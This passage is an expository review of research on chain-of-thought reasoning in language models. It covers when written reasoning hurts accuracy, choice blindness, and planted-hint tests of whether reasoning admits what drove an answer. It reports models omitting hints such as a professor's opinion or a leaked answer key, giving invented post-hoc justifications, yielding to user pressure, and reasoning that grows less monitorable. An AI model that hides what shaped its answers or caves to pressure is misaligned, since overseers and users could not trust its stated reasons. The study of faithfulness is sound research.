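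The researchers tried to improve the reasoning by telling GPT-4o to look for pairs of adjacent letters, which made sense because each arrow in the diagram limits which letter can come next. This raised its accuracy only to 68.4%. Simpler grammars gave the same pattern, except for the simplest, on which GPT-4o scored 100% either way. A likely explanation is that the model can use many small regularities in the examples at once when it answers directly, but when it writes out an argument, it picks out a few and is then committed to them.

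### Faces and licence plates

In the face task, each model saw a photo and had to pick another photo of the same person from five. All the faces in a question fitted the same description, such as young, with long brown hair and green eyes, so listing these features couldn't identify the right one. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 97.8% to 94.8%. The smallest drop, two points in the open model InternVL2 Llama3 76B, could be due to chance. Both InternVL2 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, because weaker models often replied that all the photos showed the same person.

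Participants in the bank-robbery experiment had to remember a face, while the models had every photo in front of them, so interference with memory can't explain the models' drop in accuracy. A closer human parallel is in *Let's talk about faces*, where people matched photos slightly less accurately after describing faces to one another, though they may have been tired.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025) also supports the idea that models have visual information they can't put into words. It trained models that handle both text and images on 600 named portraits of fictional people. The models could draw the right face when given a name, but did barely better than guessing when asked to describe the same face in words.

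The vehicle task is the most revealing of the three because it shows how the reasoning goes wrong. Each of ten vehicles belonged to class A or class B. One feature, whether the vehicle suited a warm or a cold climate, predicted the class for eight of the ten. Three other features were irrelevant, and each vehicle had its own licence plate. The model went through the list up to 15 times, guessing each vehicle's class and then being told whether it was right. All its earlier guesses and the feedback stayed in the prompt, so from the second pass on it could find every answer by looking up the licence plate.

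| Model | Passes needed, direct answer | Passes needed, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With chain of thought, GPT-4o did better on the first pass, when the climate rule was useful and the plates were not. But it then stayed at about eight out of ten, the score that the climate rule gives. When Liu and colleagues told it to focus on the plate and check earlier vehicles for a match, it labelled every vehicle correctly on the second pass in all 15 trials. So the model could reach the right answers by reasoning, but without that instruction it reasoned about the wrong feature.

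The model's written reasoning may also have been fairly faithful here. If it wrote about climate and then based its answer on climate, the explanation was accurate, even though that reasoning made the answer worse.

### The tasks without a consistent loss

Chain of thought greatly improved some models' scores on the logic task. The task used pairs of statements of the form "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B", which can't both be true. On one set of these pairs, GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B from 55.6% to 81.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had started higher, fell by about four to five percentage points. On the water glass task, no model's score changed by more than chance could explain.

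A model could choose an apartment by rating each feature and adding up the ratings. When one apartment was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 81% of the time when answering directly and 95% of the time with chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with chain of thought, largely because it often failed to give any answer. The original human result is also doubtful, because a large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 found no advantage for distraction over deliberation.

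Liu and colleagues attribute the results to whether models share the human limitations that cause the trouble. Some limitations are shared. Fine visual detail and complicated statistical patterns are hard to put into words, and explaining encourages both people and models to look for simple general rules. But the people in the logic experiment had no training in logic, while models have seen a great deal of it. The people choosing apartments had to remember 48 statements that appeared for four seconds each, while the models could look back at the text. In the glass task, people do better by imagining the movement, and putting their thoughts into words can disrupt this. Models probably can't imagine the movement in either condition.

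The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had only six tasks and could choose which difference mattered in each. They acknowledge that their changes to the tasks might have removed the effect in the last three. To check whether they had found more harm than a random selection of tasks would show, they drew 100,000 samples of 50 comparisons, matching their own 50, from the 378 in Sprague and colleagues' experiments. No sample had as large an average loss. This is good evidence that the psychology literature helped them find weaknesses, though the test treats 50 results from six tasks as if they were independent.

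### Newer models

All the models Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024, and o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models. No one seems to have published a repeat of the six tasks on newer models, so the best evidence comes from related tasks.

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models short records of games with unusual hidden rules. In one version of chess, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. After seeing 10 to 12 moves, the models had to work out how each piece moved. Most models got ordinary rules right more than 90% of the time. On one of the special chess rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, scored below 25%.

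Jin and colleagues describe how reasoning could cause this with a simple equation. If *e*ₖ is the error in the model's belief after step *k*, then

*e*ₖ = (1 − *γ*ₖ*α*ₖ) *e*ₖ₋₁ − *γ*ₖ*ε*ₖ

Here *α*ₖ measures how well the step addresses what the model still has wrong, from −1 to 1, *γ*ₖ is how far the step changes the model's belief, and *ε*ₖ is random error. If *γ*ₖ is 0.5 and there is no random error, a well-aimed step with *α*ₖ = 0.8 leaves 60% of the previous error, while a misleading step with *α*ₖ = −0.4 increases the error by 20%. Under their assumptions, the expected error first falls as steps are added and then rises, so there is a best length for the reasoning. The equation doesn't show that real models update their beliefs this way.

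Their experiment also differs from the grammar task in two important ways. It compared different models instead of the same model with reasoning on and off, and one of the reasoning models was a small, 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It also required every model to state the rule, whereas someone can judge letter strings without stating anything.

More recent evidence is mixed. In one category of *MMCL-Bench* (2026), where a model must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new case, turning up GPT-5.4's reasoning raised its pass rate from 4.8% to 23.8%. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. In Larni and colleagues' work on palindromes, thinking made one 2026 model worse and hardly affected another on similar tasks. Palindromes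 are letter strings, but anyone can state the rule they follow.

When a model does better by answering directly than by reasoning first, it doesn't always understand the pattern better. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models often succeeded without being able to identify the rule, and in some cases seem to have copied items from the examples they had seen. Intuitive answers can also be undesirable. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Liu and colleagues' grammar result and suggests that tests of implicit bias draw on the same kind of statistical learning. If so, reasoning could make a model less biased through the same disruption that makes it worse at grammars.

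The losses on grammars and exceptions are well established for 2024 models, but their size in current models is unknown. When a judgement depends on overall resemblance or on remembering particular cases, it is worth also testing the model without written reasoning. Reading a medical image may be such a case, though none of these experiments tested it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Whether people's stated reasons are true is a separate question from whether stating them helps. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported the classic experiment in 1977, in which people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people described differences in the stockings. When the researchers asked whether position could have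 influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they draw on the situation and on general beliefs about what makes people choose things. For example, people cite knit and texture because these are good reasons to choose stockings. Such explanations will often be right, because the general beliefs are often right, but an onlooker could have given the same explanation.

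This applies well to post-hoc explanations from language models. Agarwal and colleagues' throw-in example is nearly the same experiment, because the order of the options determined the model's answer but its explanations were about football instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 also fits, since the model could have produced that account from general knowledge of how people add.

Evidence that position influenced a choice can be stronger for a model than for the shoppers. The stockings experiment shows that position affected the group's choices, but not which individuals were affected, because someone who chose the rightmost pair might have chosen it wherever it was placed. Researchers can give the same model the same question with the options in every order, which shows whether order decided that particular answer.

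The experiment shows that people can miss a real influence on a choice when there was no good reason to prefer any option, but not that someone who turns down a job because of the salary is wrong about why. The same limit applies to models.

### Defending a choice one never made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how people explain choices they did not make. They showed participants two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, according to Wu. Many gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Later experiments also found it in moral and political opinions, although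 participants noticed between a third and a half of those swaps.

Wu repeated the experiment with people who rate AI responses. Developers use such ratings to train models. Fifty participants chose the better of two responses and then explained why, but in 200 cases the explanation page showed the response they had rejected. They noticed 9% of the swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "Lucifer" to Venus as the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

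Choice blindness shows that people can invent reasons for a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't show that they invent reasons for the choices they did make. However, explanations for swapped responses did not differ in length or timing from explanations for unswapped ones. If invented and real reasons look alike, a reader can't use detail or confidence to tell them apart. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't reported the swap, so a trace of the original decision can survive.

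Wu then tested 15 language models by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 called response A "unhelpful and repetitive" but, after being told it had chosen A, praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant".

The models succeed mostly because the earlier conversation is still in the prompt, an advantage that people lack. When the first reply contained only the choice, without the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. That was an extreme case. Only four of the 15 models became significantly more likely to accept the claim, and six almost always objected with or without the reasoning. Pressure had a much more consistent effect. When the user named the model's choice correctly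 but pushed it to change its mind, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

A cleaner test is to ask a model to explain a choice it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a 2026 paper on deception in language models, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Nothing in the text recorded a choice, and when the researchers asked for it in many separate runs, the answers were spread across the ten options. Once the model had named an option, its explanation supported that option. Since the model had made no secret choice, the explanation couldn't have been a report of its reasons for one.

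In the same experiment, when the researchers put both a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, the model gave that reason when asked. This suggests that a model's account of an earlier decision is more trustworthy when the reason is already written down, though the written reason may be false.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its own earlier answer when it could see it, but this tendency nearly disappeared when the model was told that the answer came from another model. An explanation written after an answer may therefore be biased towards defending it.

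### Reports made during a task

In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon responded to Nisbett and Wilson by distinguishing thinking aloud during a task from explaining a decision afterwards. People thinking aloud only have to put into words what already has their attention, while people explaining a decision afterwards have to remember it and fill the gaps by guessing. For example, a person multiplying 17 by 24 might say "340" and "68" along the way, which are real intermediate results. Asked about it a week later, the same person might describe the method taught at school.

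Ericsson and Simon also separated thinking aloud from explaining. Explaining why one is taking a step requires extra thought, which can change how people do the task. This helps to reconcile their view with verbal overshadowing, because the people asked to describe the bank robber had to do more than voice thoughts they already had.

According to a short summary in *Latent Introspection* (2026), they claimed only that thinking aloud can be informative about the contents of attention under suitable conditions. Probably no one noticed the position of the stockings, so thinking aloud would not have revealed it either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws a similar distinction, saying that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without having access to the process that used it. The J-lens results on arithmetic are similar, since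 the lists showed 21, 42 and 49 but not how the model had calculated them.

Like thinking aloud, a chain of thought is produced during the task, so Ericsson and Simon's argument seems to favour it over a post-hoc explanation. But their reason for trusting such reports doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes that the thoughts exist first and that speaking them changes little. A model's written steps are part of how it works out the answer, so an error in one can change the answer, whereas a person who misspeaks a number may still have the right one in mind.

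This is an advantage for long calculations, because the model has to rely partly on the written steps to reach its answer, and a reader can check them. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that the chain of thought is largely superfluous on easier datasets, where it has little influence on the answer. Experiments with filler dots and irrelevant maze steps have also shown that text can come before an answer, or even improve it, without describing how the model found it.

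The instruction also matters. "Let's think step by step" is not a request for a model to report what is already going on inside it, and a request for reasons is closer to what Ericsson and Simon called explaining.

A reasoning step can affect the answer and still leave out what shaped the step itself. Suppose the heart-disease model writes that the flat ST segment is worrying and then answers yes. Changing that sentence might well change the answer, so the sentence is a cause of it. But the patient's age, which the sentence doesn't mention, might have led the model to treat the ST segment as worrying, and the model might have called the same reading harmless in a man of 25. A person thinking aloud can also miss such an influence, but with a model, researchers can check for it by changing the age and running the question again.

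## Testing stated reasoning with planted hints

Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether it changes the model's answer, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. Because they choose the hint, they don't have to guess which influence to test, as they would when changing a patient's age to see whether it affected a diagnosis. Much of the evidence that stated reasoning can be unfaithful comes from experiments like these.

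### One question, asked twice

Suppose the question is which planet has the most known moons, and the options are A (Jupiter), B (Saturn), C (Uranus) and D (Neptune). The question and the model's replies are made up, but the hint follows the wording of a real experiment.

1. The researchers ask the question plainly. The model reasons in writing and answers B, which is correct.
2. They ask again, this time adding that a Stanford professor who is an expert in astronomy believes the answer is A.
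3. If the model now answers A, they keep the case. If it stays with B or moves to C or D, they set the case aside.
4. They read the reasoning in every case they kept and count how often the model acknowledges the hint's influence.

This gives a rate:

admission rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

In one of the kept cases, the model might write, "Jupiter is by far the largest planet, and its gravity has captured the most moons, so the answer is A." This explanation sounds sensible, but it omits the professor's opinion. Without that opinion in the prompt, the same model answered Saturn, even though it had the same information about Jupiter's gravity. Similarly, the shoppers praised the knit of stockings they had probably chosen for their position.

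The admission rate covers only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. A model that rarely follows hints could have a low admission rate and still be safer to use than one that constantly follows hints and mentions them in its explanations. Some switches also happen by chance, because a model can answer a hard question differently on different runs, and in those cases the model has no influence from the hint to report.

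### From option order to reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which the researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

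The online essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) sets out the inference behind this result. If a question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, a hint that the reasoning never mentions should make no difference. The hint did make a difference, so the question must also affect the answer in some other way. This inference is only approximate, because the hint also changes which answer the reasoning argues for, and so might act through the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

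GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 were not reasoning models. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six types of hint to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so long reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before the improvement levelled off.

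Reasoning models still mention hints more often than ordinary models do. James Chua and Owain Evans compared the two in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Barez and colleagues give the figures for one pair of models: R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, mentioned them 7% of the time. Chua and Evans hypothesize that training with rule-based rewards encourages models to be faithful, but they had no technical documentation for some of the models.

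### Twelve open-weight models

Young used the same six types of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, once without a hint and once with each type of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint or left it out.

| Type of hint | What the prompt contains | Switches | Admission rate |
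|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that appear to give the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The answer an automated grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

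The sixth type puts the hinted answer in position A without adding any text. It changed only 186 answers and is hard to score by reading, so Young left it out of this comparison.

Models most often failed to mention social pressure, whether from a professor or from an answer they had supposedly given earlier, and most often mentioned hints that involved cheating. Young had expected them to mention unobtrusive hints, such as metadata, least often. Models may comment on a leaked answer key because it is strange. The wording probably matters too, since this hint included an explicit instruction to use the information. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's overall acknowledgment rate therefore depends heavily on which hints the researchers chose.

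The rates varied even more between models than between hints, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% Chen and colleagues found. Young gives three possible reasons: these hints were more explicit, the online version of R1 may have changed, and the judge may have counted more statements as acknowledgements. Only a change to R1 could mean that the model itself had become more faithful.

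### What reaches the final answer

Many users read a model's final answer but not the reasoning trace before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer. A program searched each text for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the trace. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. In just 0.5% of cases they appeared only in the answer. Some of the models that were most open in their reasoning passed almost none of it on:

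| Model | Admission rate in the reasoning, according to Claude | Hint words in the trace but not the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

The last column can exceed the one before it because a keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude checked for signs that the answer relied on the hint. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word.

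The data in *Lie to Me* can be explained without the paper's claim that models suppress what they recognise internally. The prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a reply with only a letter and a sentence of justification leaves out nearly everything in the trace. The search also counted common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint. In the later paper, Young proposes that the gap between traces and answers is a by-product of training, not deliberate deception. Whatever the cause, a doctor who saw only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements in these experiments.

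### How the scoring changes the result

Deciding whether a model has acknowledged a hint takes judgement. Suppose it writes: "The professor says Jupiter. Jupiter is the largest planet, so it should have the most moons. The answer is A." The response mentions the professor but gives Jupiter's size as the reason. One scorer could count this as acknowledging the hint, while another could decide that the model failed to admit what drove its answer.

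*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 switches. A search for set phrases found admissions in 74.4% of them. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases where the search found nothing. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found admissions in 69.7%.

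Most of the disagreement concerned the professor. The search and panel together counted 97.3% of those cases as admissions, and Claude counted 53.9%. Young measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two scorers will sometimes agree by luck:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often they agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how many admissions each one found. For the professor hints, they agreed on 56.5% of cases and would have agreed on about 53.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the grader hints, kappa was 0.42.

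The scoring method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 according to the search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh according to Claude, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. Young did not have people label the cases by hand, so the study can't establish which method was most accurate. The differences in ranking and rates show that admission rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same scorer.

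### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the model's reasoning instead of the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes.

When the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it, but may still have used it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding √144, which could recall that 12 × 12 = 144, calculate the root, or match the problem to similar ones from its training. If researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12", the model can still get the answer another way. Interpretability researchers call this the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

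When the answer does change, the model depends on something in the text, though not necessarily on the argument. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models reason about a passage with one fact altered, such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. They then restored the original passage and asked for an answer with the old reasoning still in place. In one version, the model continued directly from its reasoning. In the other, the model received a new request containing the question, the old reasoning and the passage, in that order.

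OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the restored passage in 24.0% of cases when it continued from its reasoning, and in 78.0% when it received a new request. When the reasoning and the passage agreed, removing the reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups. A deletion test would therefore have missed that the model mostly repeated an outdated conclusion in the first set-up and mostly corrected it in the second. In two of the three models tested both ways, most of the difference between the set-ups came from whether the passage or the reasoning was last in the prompt.

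Li and colleagues also found that, for two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning gave scores within two points of keeping the whole text. The last line usually contains the conclusion, so a test that removes earlier lines but keeps the conclusion mainly shows that the model can read its own answer. It doesn't show whether the earlier lines produced that answer.

Resampling addresses this problem by having the model write new continuations from different points in its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025), by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, applies this method to hinted questions. If continuations from later points favour the hinted answer increasingly often, the hint probably adds a slight bias that builds up from sentence to sentence. A sudden change would point to one step, perhaps how the model framed the question or weighed the evidence at the end.

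Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare what each step depends on with what the text presents as its support. They divide the dependence of step *A*ᵢ on the earlier steps into two parts:

total dependence = *I*( *A*ᵢ ; *S*ᵢ | *q* ) + *I*( *A*ᵢ ; *R*ᵢ | *q*, *S*ᵢ )

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. *q* is the question, *S*ᵢ is the earlier steps that justify *A*ᵢ, and *R*ᵢ is the remaining earlier steps. For example, when multiplying 17 by 24, the lines that give 340 and 68 justify the line 340 + 68 = 408. If some other remark in the text also helped to determine 408, the second term would be above zero. The unfaithfulness score is the second term's share of the total after the terms are added up over all the steps and the final answer.

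The score tended to be higher when the model was less certain of its answer, but it had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right, so a user can't take a correct answer as a sign of faithful reasoning. The score also would not detect the professor's direct influence on the answer, because every term is conditioned on the question, including any hint in it.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

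Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined Lanham's early-answer test with inspection of the model's internal activity. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, where most questions call for recall, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to determine the model's eventual answer in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, predicted it from the model's internal activity.
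- The researchers broke off the reasoning and made the model answer.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before Gemini could find a conclusion in the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident but keeps writing as though it were still working out the answer. To measure this, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose during the reasoning. A difference of zero means that the two rose together. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The two benchmarks were closer for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

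One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. On a question about Python, by contrast, R1 first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

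A gap between the probe and the text does not make the text false. Someone who strongly suspects the answer may still check the other options, and R1's text contained no claim that it was undecided between them. The text did leave out R1's confidence. The checking added little accuracy. If R1 had stopped when the probe reached 95% confidence, it would have kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and written 68% fewer tokens.

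The researchers also examined moments when a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realisation. They write in their abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows a large change of belief. Their counts for R1 on MMLU show a weaker pattern, with such moments making up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout and 4.5% otherwise. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence of real doubt, but it also appears when the probe detects none. The researchers could not establish that either the text or the probe's reading consistently changed first.

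### The case against treating chain of thought as an explanation

Barez and colleagues draw on much of this evidence to argue that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They are responding to papers that treat it as a way to interpret the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did this, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI.

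They start by defining reasoning as faithful only if it is sound, the conclusion depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. To show how a step can fail, they use a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. A prompt contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies 32 into its last step without saying where it came from.

They also cite failures that occur without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. In other cases, a model made an error and corrected it without saying so. For example, it might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step. Anyone who followed the written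 steps would get a different answer from the model's.

Barez and colleagues offer a reason to expect such failures. A transformer does many things in parallel, but text presents one step at a time, so it can follow at most one of several routes to the answer. Haiku's two-path addition is one of their examples. They acknowledge that the evidence for this account comes mostly from smaller models. Their advice is milder than their title suggests, since they would keep chain of thought for communication but would not accept it as an explanation until someone had tested whether changing the steps changes the answer.

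### Reasoning that the model needs

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but reports that its experiments suggest the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, rather than as a story about how the model thinks.

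This matters for hint experiments because the usual hints, such as "the answer is A", are so simple that a model can follow them without writing anything about them. If the hint instead gave the right option's number as 17 × 24 − 407, most models would have to write out the multiplication to use it, and a reader would see this. The results on GPQA Diamond fit this view, since on hard questions the written reasoning and the model's internal state developed together.

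The reply is more reassuring for a developer watching for complicated plans than it is for a doctor. A model can often judge a short patient description without writing out any reasoning, so something may influence that judgement without appearing in the text. The usefulness of reasoning for monitoring can also change. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable.

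### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a network, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers, and then examined those failures in other ways.

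When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also used a method that makes a model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer. This standard is lenient, because a chain counts as faithful if even one step is influential. Both tests measure whether the reasoning influenced the answer, not whether it described all the important influences.

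Next they sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated how likely it was that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With the professor hint, the score for Google's Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model often leaves out the hint for lack of space.

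The result is weaker than it looks. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but a user who reads a single response would have only a 13% chance of seeing one. The researchers say that occasional lucky admissions would have produced similar growth for all three types of hint, and that extra attempts hardly helped these small models with the other two. But luck would also produce a nearly flat line for those two if the chance of an admission in each response were very low.

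Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can change the answer. In these equations, *p* is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *p*(plain question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(plain question, hinted reasoning) − *p*(plain question, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" is the text the model wrote after seeing the hint, which doesn't mention the hint. In an invented example, the probability of "Jupiter" is 5% with the plain question and the original reasoning. Adding the professor hint while keeping that reasoning raises it to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. Keeping the plain question but substituting the hinted reasoning, which argues from Jupiter's gravity, raises it from 5% to 60%, an indirect effect of 55 points. In the real experiment, the professor hint had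 a clear indirect effect in all three small models on every task. Part of the hint's influence therefore came through the reasoning, though in some cases the direct effect was larger.

The model that scored the study's responses was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Its labels still matched human labels 80% of the time because most responses didn't mention the hint. When the researchers repeated the dots and unlearning tests on responses with no hint words, their conclusions did not change. They do not claim that all reasoning is faithful, and they recommend testing it in several ways.

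### Where the dispute is about words

Both sides could agree on what happened with the question about moons. The professor's opinion changed the answer, the model wrote about gravity instead of the opinion, and that text made "Jupiter" more likely. Barez and colleagues would call the reasoning unfaithful because it does not disclose a relevant cause. Zaman and Srivastava would say that it might be faithful but incomplete. No experiment can settle this, because they disagree about what "faithful" means. An experiment also can't settle whether faithful reasoning must be sound. A model that reasoned badly and reported its reasoning exactly would fail Barez and colleagues' definition but pass one that requires only an accurate report.

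How often models leave out a decisive influence is an empirical question, but the published rates don't yet give a firm answer, since R1 alone has scored 39%, 59%, 75% and 95% with different hints and scorers. The claim that matters most for METR's reply, that models leave out such influences less often when a task forces them to work in writing, is also an empirical one.

Young's results count against the strongest version of Barez and colleagues' argument, that the design of transformers makes such omissions unavoidable. All 12 models write one token at a time, yet their admission rates ranged from about 40% to 90%. No short text could describe everything a network computes, but a model can mention a professor's hint in a few words.

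The difference between an unfaithful explanation from a lender and a merely incomplete one matters little to someone in CK's position. If the lender refused her because of her address but cites only her income, she will contest the wrong thing.

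## Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanation

When a lender tells CK that it refused her because of her income, she can predict how it would treat other applicants. Someone with the same address and a higher income should have a better chance, while a better address alone should not help. Anyone with access to the scoring system can test both predictions. If they fail, income was not the reason, or was only part of it.

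Mayne and colleagues test faithfulness by measuring how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The test needs no planted hint, which is an advantage because newer models follow such hints less often.

### Measuring the gain

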